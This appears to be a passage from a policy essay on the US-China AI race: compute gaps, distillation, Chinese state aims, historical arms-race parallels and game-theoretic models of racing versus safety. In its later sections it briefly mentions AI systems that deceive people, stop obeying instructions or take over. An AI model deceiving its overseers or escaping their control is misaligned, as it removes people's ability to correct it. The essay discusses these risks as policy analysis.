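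**China could get more chips.** Doubling Chinese compute changes the ratio as much as halving American compute, so under the reconstructed rule it would shorten the American lead by another 3.25 months. If that happened while American laboratories were running at half their present compute, the ratio would be four to one, and the lead would be zero or 3.25 months, depending on how copying works. But export controls could also tighten. 80,000 Hours expects about two thirds of Chinese AI compute to come from American chips by the end of 2027. Without those chips, China would fall about five months further behind.

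*Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) found that Chinese chips were closing the gap on several measures but still faced major bottlenecks. Paul Triolo, a consultant at DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, told VOA that 2027 will be "a critical year" for showing whether Chinese hardware can sustain long training runs. A slowdown planned around today's American lead in compute would need to be checked against the results of those runs.

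**Chinese laboratories could overtake American ones through their own innovations.** They have produced important methods for getting more out of each chip. ChinaTalk argues that there is no particular reason to expect laboratories with little compute to discover such methods faster than laboratories with a lot, which can run more experiments, and that American companies adopt the Chinese methods anyway. This is persuasive for the average laboratory, but a single Chinese company that doesn't depend on copying could keep its pace while the rest slowed down.

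ByteDance may be trying to compete without copying other companies' models. AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* reports that its founder, Zhang Yiming, banned its AI division from distilling them. According to the Chinese outlet LatePost, he argued that copying Claude could at best keep narrowing the gap and would make it hard to take the lead. The Information reported instead that he wanted to avoid trouble with the White House. Interconnected's *Why Do Some Chinese AI Labs Distill*, whose author recently visited most of the leading Chinese laboratories, objects to claims that the whole country distills, because Anthropic's February report named three companies. The most useful measurement for judging the effect of a slowdown would be how far behind the best Chinese laboratory is among those that copy least, and the published averages don't show this.

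### What speeding up adds

Sacks has said that with a lead of six to nine months, "every month counts." Copying by rivals reduces the value of each month the United States gains by moving faster.

Suppose faster research lets American companies reach some capability six months sooner. If Chinese laboratories copy nothing, or always recover the same number of months by copying, the lead grows by the full six months. If copying recovers half the gap, the lead grows by three months, and China also reaches the capability three months sooner. On the same assumptions, doubling American research compute would add 3.25 months to the lead in the first case and about 1.6 in the second, and would be enormously expensive. If IFP is right, ending distillation would add about 6.5 months and would not require training any model sooner.

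Bringing forward the date when China builds a dangerous model matters most for the dangers that officials cite when they argue for speed. For example, officials may fear a Chinese model that can break into power stations. If American development speeds up by six months and Chinese development by three, American defenders get three more months with the better model, but the Chinese model also arrives three months sooner.

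## Whether China is racing, and whether American speed makes it race

Chinese laboratories would probably slow down somewhat if American ones did, because they would have less to copy. But a government determined to reach AGI first could respond by spending more and making its companies work together. How much of its lead America can safely give up therefore depends partly on what the Chinese government wants.

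### Signs of a sprint

A government racing to AGI would show signs of it, though no single sign would be proof. Its leaders would name AGI as a goal, at least in instructions to the officials responsible for it. It would give a few laboratories more money than any commercial return could justify. If chips were scarce, the government would take them from companies serving customers and pool them for one or two very large projects. It would stop researchers from publishing and accept risks it normally avoids, such as building systems its own regulators could not control.

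The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bomb, did most of this, and its secrecy helped reveal it. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British journals had stopped publishing papers on nuclear fission. He concluded that the work had become a military secret and wrote to Stalin, urging him to build a bomb.

### What the Chinese state has done

China's 2017 plan measured success by the size of its core AI industry, which was to be worth more than 1 trillion yuan by 2030. In December 2026 the industry ministry put the figure at over 1.2 trillion yuan, or $179 billion, according to 24 Chasa's *Основният сектор на индустрията за изкуствен интелект в Китай надхвърли 1,2 трилиона*. The two figures may not count the same things, but a country could reach either by selling products such as speech recognition for call centres, without developing frontier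 AI.

The AI Plus programme of August 2025 is about adoption. Vedomosti's *Коммунисты и ИИ* (2026) reports that it aims for AI devices, agents and applications to reach 70 percent penetration across the economy by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030. Transformer found no reference to AGI or superintelligence in the programme. The five-year plan of March 2026 does include a promise to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence", but without a date or budget. Qian's *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement* quotes an official passage that mentions AGI after a list of other kinds of AI to encourage, including robots and swarms.

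The Chinese term for AGI translates more directly as "general-purpose artificial intelligence", so officials who use it may not mean a machine that matches people at everything. But William Hannas and Huey-Meei Chang, who study Chinese science at Georgetown University, assume in CSET's *Chinese artificial general intelligence myths and misinformation* that China is on a "quest" for AGI. They list the term itself first among common misconceptions.

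China's spending is mixed evidence of whether it is racing. ChinaTalk's *An anon asks the question* presents a debate between a believer in a Chinese race to AGI and a sceptic, and the believer points to the state's "big funds". The largest, the third round of the national semiconductor fund, pays for chips and had 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion) in 2024. A national AI fund set up in January 2025 had 60 billion yuan (about $8 billion). American firms invested $490 billion in AI in 2025 alone, according to JPMorganChase. China would need its own chips to race to AGI, but under American export controls it would also need them to run AI in hospitals and factories, so the chip fund is consistent with either aim.

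The state has also moved closer to at least one leading laboratory. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* describes DeepSeek as partly state-owned, with no conventional business model and a valuation based partly on expected state support. Even so, DeepSeek had only a twentieth of Anthropic's staff at the end of 2025, and Qian puts pay at Chinese laboratories at roughly an eighth of the American level, though a government in a hurry could have raised both.

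Transformer reports that by spring 2026 Beijing had made no concerted move to centralise compute. This is the best evidence that China is not sprinting, because chips are so scarce that leaving them scattered among competing companies slows it considerably. A secret cluster is possible, but it would have to draw on the same small supply.

Rendall and colleagues see none of the nuclear arms race's secrecy and technology controls in China's AI development. DeepSeek intends to keep publishing its models' parameters, although some other Chinese companies have withheld theirs for commercial reasons.

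Chinese regulators have written about the danger of losing control of AI since 2024. Prothom Alo's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* reports that their official safety framework added a principle of "trusted application, preventing loss of control" in 2025. Xi Jinping told a conference in July 2026 that AI should always remain under human control. The writer Richard Hanania asks why a state that readily censors video games isn't already slowing AI research. Some Chinese engineers told *The Wall Street Journal*, in an article carried as Mint's *China also thinks AI could kill us* (2026), that the apocalypse seems a distant concern because they trail the Americans by months or more. Chinese officials seem willing to bear some risk because they think the worst danger is still some way off.

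### What the companies say

Chinese companies talk about AGI much more freely than the state does. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, has called AGI the company's primary objective, as Amadori and colleagues note. Leading figures from Moonshot, Alibaba and Tencent spoke at AGI-Next, a summit held by Zhipu and Tsinghua University in January 2026, according to ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026*. Chen Deli of DeepSeek told a conference in November 2025 that AI could eliminate most jobs within 10 to 20 years, and that AI companies should warn people which jobs would go first.

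Some companies also want AI that improves itself. Zhipu's co-founder, Tang Jie, told employees in July 2026 that the company would focus on this for two years in an effort called the "Touch High Project". He also promised to spend billions of dollars on understanding how AI makes decisions. Tencent's chief AI scientist has called recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea", according to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026).

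AGI often means something more modest in China than in San Francisco. The Asia Society's visitors found that Chinese laboratories define it as AI "smart enough to do human work" and treat it as one long-term goal among several. The term is also used in marketing. Qian's *Inside China's Giant AGI Wiki* describes an "AGI Bar" in Shanghai that mocks the hype by advertising itself as all about bubbles.

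Spending is better evidence of China's aims than rhetoric is. Zhipu had raised around $2 billion by spring 2026, including its stock market flotation, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI. What company founders say still matters, because they advise officials and may persuade them. In June 2026 Kyle Chan described China as "AI-pilled but not AGI-pilled", meaning that it believed in AI as a useful technology but was not fixated on AGI. By November, jacquesthibs had the impression that Chinese companies were convinced about AGI but not about superintelligence. These are two people's impressions, and Chan's was mostly about the state, but they suggest that a description of Chinese aims can go out of date within months.

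### Adoption or a hidden sprint?

On one reading, Beijing wants AI to support growth, cope with an ageing workforce, maintain political control and reduce its dependence on American suppliers to zero. In Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI "race"?* (2026), Chan compares this to China's earlier approach to computers and the internet. VandeHei (2026), in *Inside China's mind on AI*, likewise finds that Beijing is preoccupied with state control and adoption. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment told Transformer that the Communist Party asks what a technology can do for its goals five years from now.

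On the other reading, China's apparent lack of a serious AGI programme is either a disguise or temporary. Beijing has good reason to hide such a programme, and if none exists, it could start one quickly. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, expects China to be a formidable competitor once the Party mobilises. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, worries about a late start because the longer a country waits, the more it has to pay to catch up, which he thinks could lead to very dangerous outcomes. Finally, a model that can hack into power stations is dangerous whatever its owners built it to do.

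The two aims, adoption and AGI, are also hard to tell apart. Zhu Songchun, who runs a state-backed AGI institute in Beijing, and Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, both think that true AGI will need a body that can interact with the physical world. If they are right, China's spending on robots pays for both adoption and AGI. A shortage of chips may also explain some of China's caution. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, points out that betting everything on huge training runs would make little sense for laboratories with few chips. Those laboratories might choose differently if they had more.

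The public evidence fits the first reading better, chiefly because nobody has pooled the chips. The second reading is still a good reason to watch China closely, but its point about capability weakens much of the talk of a race. If chips and copying limit how good Chinese models are, more enthusiasm in Beijing cannot improve them much in the short run, and America already has some control over both limits.

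Rivalry in AI is not an American invention, though the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence may largely be one. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge, whom Rendall and colleagues quote, concludes that people linked to the United States have constructed that story "almost entirely". David Edelman, a former Obama official who spoke alongside Chan, thinks that American politicians use the race mainly to justify policies they already want, and that competition is "more baked into the dynamic in China".

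### Beijing's response to the slowdown calls

On 13 September 2026, the day after Amodei called for slower progress, China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, published an article calling AI the "core engine of a new round of technological revolution" and the main battleground of China's rivalry with the United States. NDTV Profit's *China Spy Chief Warns Of AI Risks As Anthropic CEO Urges Brakes* found no mention of Amodei's proposal in the article and no sign that Chen had timed it as a reply. Chen's own worries about AI were mostly about what foreigners might do with it. He feared "hostile forces" would spread rumours and steal data, and named Anthropic's Mythos and an OpenAI model as threats to Chinese infrastructure. He also warned that countries ahead in AI might use national security as an excuse to restrict technology and monopolise standards.

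The next day, Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun dismissed the American calls as "fearmongering" from a "Cold War playbook", TechRadar's *Pacing The Frontier* reports. But on the same day, China's internet regulator accepted part of the reason for those calls in a new edition of its safety framework, which describes AI as increasingly able to deceive people.

The rejection is less informative than it looks, because Amodei's essay also asked for tighter chip controls on China, and no Chinese spokesman was likely to welcome that combination. Rejecting a slowdown on equal terms would have been stronger evidence. Zhou Mi, a researcher at a Chinese government institute, made a sharper criticism, telling Qi that Americans assume other countries "will do to them what they would do to others".

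By November the official language had changed a little. *Qiushi*, the Party's theory journal, published a warning that an intelligence explosion could produce AI with goals of its own that threatened human survival. According to jacquesthibs, Sheehan considers this the strongest such statement in a Chinese outlet of that authority. It included no call to slow down, and some readers took it as the journal's own opinion. A few days later Trump said he and Xi had agreed on "joint guardrails", and the Chinese account of their meeting gave little more detail.

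### How fear could start the race

Zhou's complaint is close to what political scientists call a security dilemma, a term John Herz introduced in 1950. American officials don't know what China would do with AGI, so to protect their country they restrict China's access to chips and urge American companies to hurry. Chinese officials see these steps as preparation for dominance, especially when American executives write openly about a lasting advantage. They can't be sure of American intentions either, so they fund domestic chips and press their laboratories to catch up. American officials then cite the new Chinese spending as proof that they were right to hurry. Both countries end up less safe, although neither may have wanted to attack.

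Expectations alone can lead China to sprint, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose Beijing values neither country sprinting at 10, sprinting alone at 8 (because sprinting is costly and risky), both sprinting at 4, and holding back while America sprints at 0. If it sees a 25 percent chance that America will sprint, holding back is worth 7.5 on average and sprinting is worth 7, so it holds back. At 50 percent, holding back is worth 5 and sprinting is worth 6, so it sprints. Its choice changes when the chance of an American sprint passes one in three, even though its aims stay the same.

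Now suppose that Beijing wants dominance and values sprinting alone at 12. Sprinting is then its better choice whatever it expects America to do, so American restraint can't prevent a race. The disagreement about Chinese aims is largely about which of these two descriptions is more accurate.

Robert Jervis argued in 1978 that the security dilemma is worst when attacking is easier than defending and when states can't tell offensive weapons from defensive ones. AI meets the second condition, because a hospital can use a model that finds software flaws to protect its systems, and a cyber command can use the same model to attack. Rendall and colleagues add that AI is much harder to count than planes or missiles, so each side may misjudge how far ahead the other is. A national project modeled on the Manhattan Project, which the congressional commission proposed in 2024, would make matters worse.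 Beijing would infer from it that Washington had begun to sprint, much as Flyorov inferred from the missing papers that the Americans were working on a bomb.

### Has American pressure changed China?

The clearest case is Mythos, which Anthropic announced in April 2026. Beijing reacted with alarm and pushed Chinese companies to match it, according to Mint. In August, Zhipu claimed to have done so. Beijing was reacting to an American model rather than a speech, so faster American releases could bring more such pushes, although a slower pace might only postpone them.

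Chan thinks chip controls slow Chinese laboratories now but also give Beijing a strong incentive to build a supply chain that needs no foreign help. China already had that ambition in 2014, when it set up its first national semiconductor fund, eight years before the Biden controls. The controls probably made it urgent, and pushed private companies that had preferred Nvidia's chips to buy Chinese ones.

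There is less evidence about the effects of race talk. Samm Sacks, a researcher at the think tank New America, was at a conference in Shanghai when the White House published its 2025 AI Action Plan. A Chinese participant said that the plan's opening line, about a race for "global dominance", made life very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety rules. This is one person's remark, but race talk could plausibly do damage by weakening the people on the other side who favour caution.

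There is also evidence against the idea that American speed makes China race. By spring 2026, Beijing had not pooled its compute, despite more than three years of chip controls and much talk of Manhattan Projects. Either Chinese officials are harder to provoke than the theory predicts, or they did not believe that America was racing. Rendall and colleagues note that Washington has been inconsistent, most obviously when it let Nvidia sell better chips to China.

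A Chinese programme driven by its own aims would look different from one driven by fear of America:

| What to look at | If China is reacting to America | If China is following its own aims |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | New programmes soon after American releases, controls or announcements | New programmes that follow five-year plans and domestic problems |
| Content | Copies of whatever America has just built, such as models for hacking | AI for factories, public services and political control |
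| American restraint | Spending and secrecy fall, perhaps slowly | Little changes |

AI Plus fits the right-hand column and the push to match Mythos fits the left. China's chip policy is harder to place. In 2025 Washington let Nvidia resume sales of the H20, a weaker chip made for China, but Beijing discouraged companies from buying it. Beijing may always have wanted independence, or it may have stopped trusting American supplies after three years of export controls. If the second explanation is right, relaxing the controls would not quickly undo their effects.

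### The German bomb

States have often misjudged their rivals in technology. In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter warning President Franklin Roosevelt that Germany might be able to build an atomic bomb. The fear was reasonable, since chemists in Berlin had discovered fission months earlier and Germany had some of the world's best physicists. That fear helped bring about the Manhattan Project.

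The German army decided in 1942 that an atomic bomb would come too late for the war. German physicists went on working towards a small reactor, which never sustained a chain reaction. In late 1944, an American intelligence team read papers captured in Strasbourg and learned how far behind the Germans were. By then the American project employed more than 100,000 people, and it didn't slow down. The physicist Joseph Rotblat resigned because the reason for the work had gone, but hardly anyone followed him. The United States used its bombs against Japan, which was not close to having one.

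Starting the Manhattan Project was still defensible. Coming second to Nazi Germany during a world war could have been a catastrophe, and nobody could inspect German laboratories. Today anyone can download and test many of the best Chinese models. The more useful lesson is that a project begun in fear of a rival is hard to stop, because it acquires staff, budgets and purposes of its own. American AI companies also have commercial reasons to continue. Anyone who justifies speed by Chinese racing should therefore state in advance what evidence would persuade them to slow down.

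### The bomber and missile gaps

In the mid-1950s American intelligence expected the Soviet Union to have many hundreds of long-range bombers within a few years. Part of the evidence came from a 1955 air show in Moscow, where the Soviet air force seems to have flown the same few aircraft past spectators more than once. Congress gave the American air force about $900 million more than President Eisenhower had requested. The Soviet Union ended up with fewer than 200 such bombers.

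Fear of Soviet missiles followed the launch of Sputnik in 1957. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted that his country was turning out missiles like sausages, and some American analysts expected it to have hundreds by the early 1960s. John F. Kennedy campaigned for president on the "missile gap". In September 1961, helped by satellite photographs, American intelligence cut its estimate of Soviet intercontinental missile launchers to between 10 and 25. The Soviet Union actually had about four, and America already had dozens.

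Kennedy expanded the missile force anyway, and by 1967 it included 1,000 Minuteman missiles. Khrushchev, visibly behind by 1962, secretly sent shorter-range missiles to Cuba that year, partly to make up the difference. The American buildup helped to start the race that America had wrongly feared was already happening, and by about 1970 the Soviet Union had more intercontinental missiles than the United States.

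The missile gap is the closest parallel to AI, because in both cases Americans overestimated a rival by believing its own claims. Khrushchev wanted people to think he was ahead, and Chinese planners announce ambitious targets, which Qian thinks Americans regularly mistake for achievements. Of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025, although people cite researchers who have returned to China as a sign that it is winning. The parallel is imperfect because China really is close behind in AI, while the Soviet missile force hardly existed. Americans today are therefore more likely to misjudge China's intentions than its capabilities.

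### The Soviet biological weapons programme

A state can also wrongly assume that its rival is not racing. The United States gave up biological weapons in 1969, and in 1972 it and the Soviet Union signed a treaty banning them. Soviet leaders then secretly expanded their programme, partly through Biopreparat, which posed as a civilian producer of medicines and came to employ tens of thousands of people.

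Western governments suspected cheating, especially after anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk in 1979 and killed more than 60 people. But Moscow blamed tainted meat, and some prominent Western scientists believed it. Nobody in the West grasped the scale of the work until Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of the institutes, defected to Britain in 1989. Because of that mistaken trust, Western countries spent little on defences and did not add inspections to the treaty.

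The Soviet biological weapons program is a reason to worry about relying on China's public documents. The Soviet Union signed a ban on these weapons and broke it for nearly two decades behind a civilian front, Biopreparat, even though the United States had given up its own program. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's former deputy head, later wrote that he and his colleagues had assumed the Americans were still working on such weapons in secret. So even real restraint may fail to reassure a rival that cannot verify it.

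An AGI programme would be harder to hide than a germ laboratory, because it needs huge numbers of scarce chips and data centres that use as much electricity as a city. If better software reduces those needs, hiding will get easier. Racing the Soviet Union to develop anthrax weapons would not have helped the West. Inspections, vaccines and better intelligence would have protected people more, and for AI the equivalent would begin with tracking where China's chips go. If Chinese start-ups suddenly lost their chips to a national project, or well-known researchers stopped publishing, that would be a more serious warning than another speech about leading the world.

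## What added speed costs in safety and stability

Even if China were sprinting towards AGI, the United States should speed up only if doing so would remove more danger than it added. Developers in a hurry may skip tests or build systems they don't understand, and a rival that fears defeat may attack or take risks of its own.

Much of the work on the risks of racing to superintelligence is theoretical, because nobody has done it before. Mathematical models can explain why careful people might take risks in a race, but they can't measure how large those risks are.

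### Cutting safety to win

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known model of the trade-off between speed and safety. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team is randomly assigned a level of capability and chooses a level of safety from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete precautions). A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI avoids a disaster, so a team that wins with a safety level of 0.7 has a 30 percent chance of causing one.

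A team gets a payoff of 1 if it builds a successful AI and 0 if anyone causes a disaster. If another team succeeds, it gets 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. When e is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins, and when e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams have an enmity of 1, capability ranges from 0 to 1, and neither team knows its own capability or its rival's. Both start with a safety level of 0.9. If one team lowers its safety by 0.01, its chance of winning rises by one percentage point. A win is worth about 0.9 to it, so it gains 0.009. The cut also makes a disaster one percentage point more likely if the team wins, which happens half the time, so it loses 0.005. Because the gain is larger than the loss, the team lowers its safety. The other team has the same incentive, and both keep cutting until the gain equals the loss, at a safety level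 of 0.5. The race then has a 50 percent chance of ending in disaster, and each team's expected payoff is 0.25, compared with 0.5 if both had taken full precautions.

If n teams have capabilities ranging from 0 to μ, and e is the level of enmity between them, they settle on a safety level of μ/(en), capped at 1. More teams or more enmity make the race more dangerous. A larger μ makes it safer because winning then depends more on skill and less on cutting corners.

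The table applies the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues to four races.

| Race | Risk if no team knows any capability | Risk if each team knows only its own | Risk if every team knows them all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1, μ = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, enmity 1, μ = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5, μ = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Two teams, enmity 1, μ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

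Each of these races becomes more dangerous when teams know how capable they or their rivals are, because a team that knows it is weak, or that a rival is just behind it, has a definite reason to gamble. Better spying could therefore make two evenly matched countries more reckless. But the countries would also need information about each other to check that both were keeping an agreement, and Armstrong and colleagues warn that secrecy makes trust harder.

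One part of the model supports the case for a large American lead. When everyone's capability is public, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. Suppose the enmity is 1 and the leader is 0.3 ahead in capability. It can choose a safety level of 0.3, because its rival would have to drop to zero safety to overtake it and would gain nothing by winning. With a lead of 0.8, it could choose a safety level of 0.8. This applies only to a lead in capability, such as one that comes from having more chips, because a team can't become safer by cutting precautions to get ahead.

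### What the model assumes

The percentages depend on some strong assumptions: the first AI settles everything, so the losers never get another try; precautions always slow a team down; and complete precautions remove all the risk. In reality, a test might catch a fault that would have delayed the team by months, and nobody knows how to remove all the risk. Nobody can measure μ for real AI research either, so the 50 percent is an illustration rather than a forecast. The incentive to cut safety when a rival is close is more believable than any particular figure.

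Armstrong and colleagues also assume that teams with maximum enmity never consider a disaster worse than a rival's victory. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) drops this assumption. In its model, two states each choose to race or pause. Racing brings a 15 percent risk of catastrophe, and the harm from a catastrophe can be much greater than the benefit of winning.

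The outcome depends on how much each state fears catastrophe and how far one leads the other. If both fear catastrophe enough, each pauses whatever the other does. If both fear losing the race more, both race, which is most likely when they are nearly level. In between, each would pause if it trusted the other to do the same. The leader may also pause while the follower races, because the follower sees a small chance of overtaking and worries less about losing control. American opponents of a slowdown fear this last case, and the model partly supports their concern.

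The 15 percent comes from surveys of AI researchers. In one group of more than 2,700, between 38 and 51 percent saw at least a 10 percent chance of an extremely bad outcome. But these researchers were estimating the total danger, not how much racing adds to it. Roussel and colleagues attribute the whole 15 percent to racing because their model assumes that pausing is perfectly safe. The paper has not been peer reviewed, and two of its authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence.

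### The case for racing on its own terms

People who want to race to superintelligence usually believe that the first country to build it will gain a decisive military advantage, and that governments know this and will act rationally to survive. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) accept both beliefs for the sake of argument but conclude that racing is still a mistake. A country that raced would have to avoid a war with a rival trying to stop it, then keep control of the AI. Even if it managed both, the few people who controlled the AI could have enough power to end democracy at home.

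They therefore see the race as a trust dilemma, in which each side would prefer mutual restraint and races only because it expects the other to race. They reject the comparison with a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does.

*Against racing to AGI*, by Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum, starts with a prisoner's dilemma between two countries. Each gets a payoff of 3 if neither races and 2 if both do. A country that races alone gets 4 and leaves the other with 0. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum then lower the payoff when both race from 2 to 1, because racing makes catastrophes more likely, and the lone racer's payoff from 4 to 3, because a lead may not bring dominance. Only the order of these numbers is meant to matter.

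But even after both cuts, a country never does worse by racing. If its rival holds back, it gets 3 whether or not it races. If its rival races, it gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. The case for restraint therefore needs further support, and the paper argues that holding back makes a rival less likely to race and that cooperation has benefits of its own. If those benefits raised the payoff for mutual restraint from 3 to 4, holding back would be better whenever the rival was more than 50 percent likely to hold back too.

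Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on whether a state should race if its rival is certain to. They note that human extinction might be much worse than a rival's dominance, which could make joining the race a mistake even then. But a rival racing alone could also cause extinction, so this argument depends on how much a second racer adds to that risk.

### War before anyone wins

If China believed an American AI could soon disable China's nuclear weapons, it would have a reason to attack American data centres or chip factories before the AI was finished. Katzke and Futerman think a limited attack, using hacking or conventional weapons, might look less dangerous to Beijing than permanent defeat.

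They see only three ways for a leader to avoid the risk of attack. Its rival might not understand what is at stake, but that contradicts the belief that everyone knows how important superintelligence is. The leader might keep its project secret, but the enormous data centres it needs are hard to hide. Or the rival might think it could still win, in which case the race is close and the leader could lose. A large and visible lead, which supporters of racing want for safety's sake, would therefore give a rival the most reason to attack.

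Rendall and colleagues also fear a war but give several reasons to doubt that a country would start one to stop an AI. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and a cyberattack might not do enough damage. Bombing a nuclear power over what looks like ordinary software research is also hard to imagine. They think an attack would become more likely if one country's AI were plainly undergoing an intelligence explosion. In the Cuban missile crisis, the United States was prepared to risk nuclear war to stop a shift in power.

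A war could also start by accident. A race would bring AI into armed forces sooner and leave leaders less time to think in a crisis. A weaker country might let a machine decide when to launch its nuclear weapons, and the Soviet "dead hand" system is a precedent for this. Taiwan adds to the danger because it makes many of the world's advanced chips and China claims it.

The risk of a deliberate attack depends as much on what a rival believes as on how fast research is going. When a president says that whoever wins AI wins, he gives other countries a reason to fear losing, even if no American laboratory speeds up as a result.

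### Less time to keep control

An AI able to defeat China's armed forces could also threaten the United States if it stopped obeying instructions. Katzke and Futerman add that superintelligence would give a decisive advantage only if its abilities grew extremely fast, since a rival could otherwise keep up. Such fast growth would also leave developers the least time to notice that something was wrong. They don't estimate how likely this is. They argue that anyone who expects superintelligence to be powerful enough to be decisive should also expect losing control of it to be disastrous.

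*Against racing to AGI* explains how speed could make AI development more dangerous. Suppose a race doubles the pace of AI progress, so that a model stays at the frontier for three months instead of six. Safety researchers then have half as long to study it, or to use it in their research, before a more dangerous model replaces it. Many safety tests would also become less useful, because a test that finds a model dangerous protects people only if the developer is able and willing to stop.

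More safety research would not be enough by itself. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list five possible catastrophes, and making an AI pursue its developers' aims would directly prevent only one of them, a takeover by the AI. The others are deliberate misuse, a war to stop a rival's AI, a gradual transfer of power to machines, and a series of disruptions that together overwhelm society. Dealing with these takes laws, negotiations and new habits, which don't develop faster just because research does.

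Many AI researchers take the risk of losing control of AI seriously. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 40 percent of respondents saw at least an even chance of power-seeking AI emerging by 2043. That figure doesn't measure how likely such an AI would be to succeed, or how much slowing research would help.

Three of the papers discussed here share authors. Dung helped write all three (*Against racing to AGI*, the paper with Rendall and the paper with Roussel), and Hellrigel-Holderbaum helped write two. The papers' agreement is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among three separate groups would be.

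### Racing and losing anyway

The United States could accept all of these risks and still lose the race, since at most one country can win. Rendall and colleagues put losing first among their three dangers, ahead of war and loss of control. If American racing provoked China to race too, the United States' steady lead might become less certain.

Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University's School of Transnational Law, makes a related case against removing safety rules to win the race. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, he rejects the assumptions that the resulting lead would last, that safety rules greatly slow companies down, and that the extra speed would make a country more secure.

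On the first point, he notes that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9 to 2 percent in 13 months. That is good evidence that China can catch up on some tests, but Epoch still puts the average American lead at about seven months. On the second, he cites studies finding that much environmental regulation had little effect on competitiveness and sometimes encouraged invention. This evidence is fairly weak, because a car maker that has years to meet a pollution limit is in a different position from an AI laboratory that has to postpone a training run.

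His third argument is the most convincing. Weaker rules could expose a country to cyberattacks and AI-generated propaganda now, to biological weapons that are easier to make later, and eventually to AI systems nobody can control. Since AI spreads quickly, rivals and criminals would soon have the dangerous abilities too. Some safety rules can also help a country keep its lead. Parrack argues that American laboratories are not on course to keep out foreign spies, and that a slower pace would give them time to improve. A month of security work might prevent the theft of several months of research.

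### How speed could make the world safer

Sarah Kreps, a political scientist at Cornell University, argues instead that faster AGI development could make relations between great powers more stable. Her essay appears in the same 2025 volume as Fearon's chapter. Rendall and colleagues cite her among scholars who think AGI might prevent wars that begin with a mistake, since it may be less prone than people to bias and emotion. They add that AGI could help governments monitor arms control agreements.

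Faster development might also shorten a dangerous period in which neither country knows what AGI can do or who will have it first. But these benefits depend on the AGI being good, and a race might produce bad AGI sooner. An AI that isn't quite good enough could misread a crisis that a human would understand, or an enemy could trick it. If AGI does prevent wars, getting it six months earlier adds six months of protection, which may not be worth a higher chance that it goes wrong.

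A better argument for speed is that safety researchers need advanced models to study, because what they learn from weak ones may not apply to strong ones. Advanced models may also do some of the safety research themselves. *Against racing to AGI* recognises that if safety work depends on frontier models, slowing AI development also slows safety work. But this supports continuing to build better models more than it supports hurrying from one to the next, since researchers also need time with each.

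Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, makes the most direct argument for giving up part of a lead to improve safety. He wants the United States to be far enough ahead that it can "cash in" some of its lead, for example by doing extra safety work during an intelligence explosion. It could then set up international safety rules from a position of strength. The model by Armstrong and colleagues partly supports his argument, since a leader with a bigger advantage in capability can take more precautions.

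For this to work, China would have to let the United States get that far ahead without attacking. The United States would then have to persuade, frighten or disarm China without unacceptable losses. It would also have to want to use its lead to improve safety. Rendall and colleagues doubt that it would, because the Trump administration has announced a goal of global dominance and shown little concern about whether superintelligence would be safe.

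### How much extra risk is worth taking?

A simple calculation shows how much risk a country should accept for a better chance of leading. Let S be the chance of avoiding catastrophe, p the chance that the United States leads, and L the share of the future's value that a rival's win would destroy. If a catastrophe destroys everything, the expected value of the future is

S × (1 − (1 − p) × L)

Suppose a rival's win would destroy 30 percent of the future's value, and speed raises America's chance of leading from 80 to 90 percent. If catastrophe is avoided, the expected share of that value preserved is 1 − 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.94 without the extra speed and 0.97 with it. Speed is therefore worthwhile only if it lowers S, the chance of avoiding catastrophe, by no more than about 3 percent of its starting value (0.94 ÷ 0.97 ≈ 0.969). If S started at 95 percent, it could drop to about 92 percent before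 speed became a mistake.

The next table changes one input at a time.

| Change to the example | Largest fall in S that speed can justify |
|---|---|
| None | 3.1% |
| A rival's win destroys 10% of the future's value | 1.0% |
| A rival's win destroys 60% | 6.4% |
| A rival's win destroys 90% | 9.9% |
| Speed raises the chance of leading from 80% to only 82% | 0.6% |
| Speed raises the chance of leading from 80% to 100% | 6.0% |
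| Speed raises the chance of leading from 50% to 60% | 3.4% |

The result depends mostly on the harm of a rival's win and on how much speed improves the chance of leading. These matter about equally because the calculation multiplies them. The starting chance of leading hardly matters. Someone who expects permanent worldwide tyranny would put the harm near 100 percent, while someone who expects China to have slightly better software for six months would put it near zero. There is more evidence for estimating how much speed improves the chance of leading. If Chinese companies copy half of any American gain, for example, the improvement is smaller than it seems.

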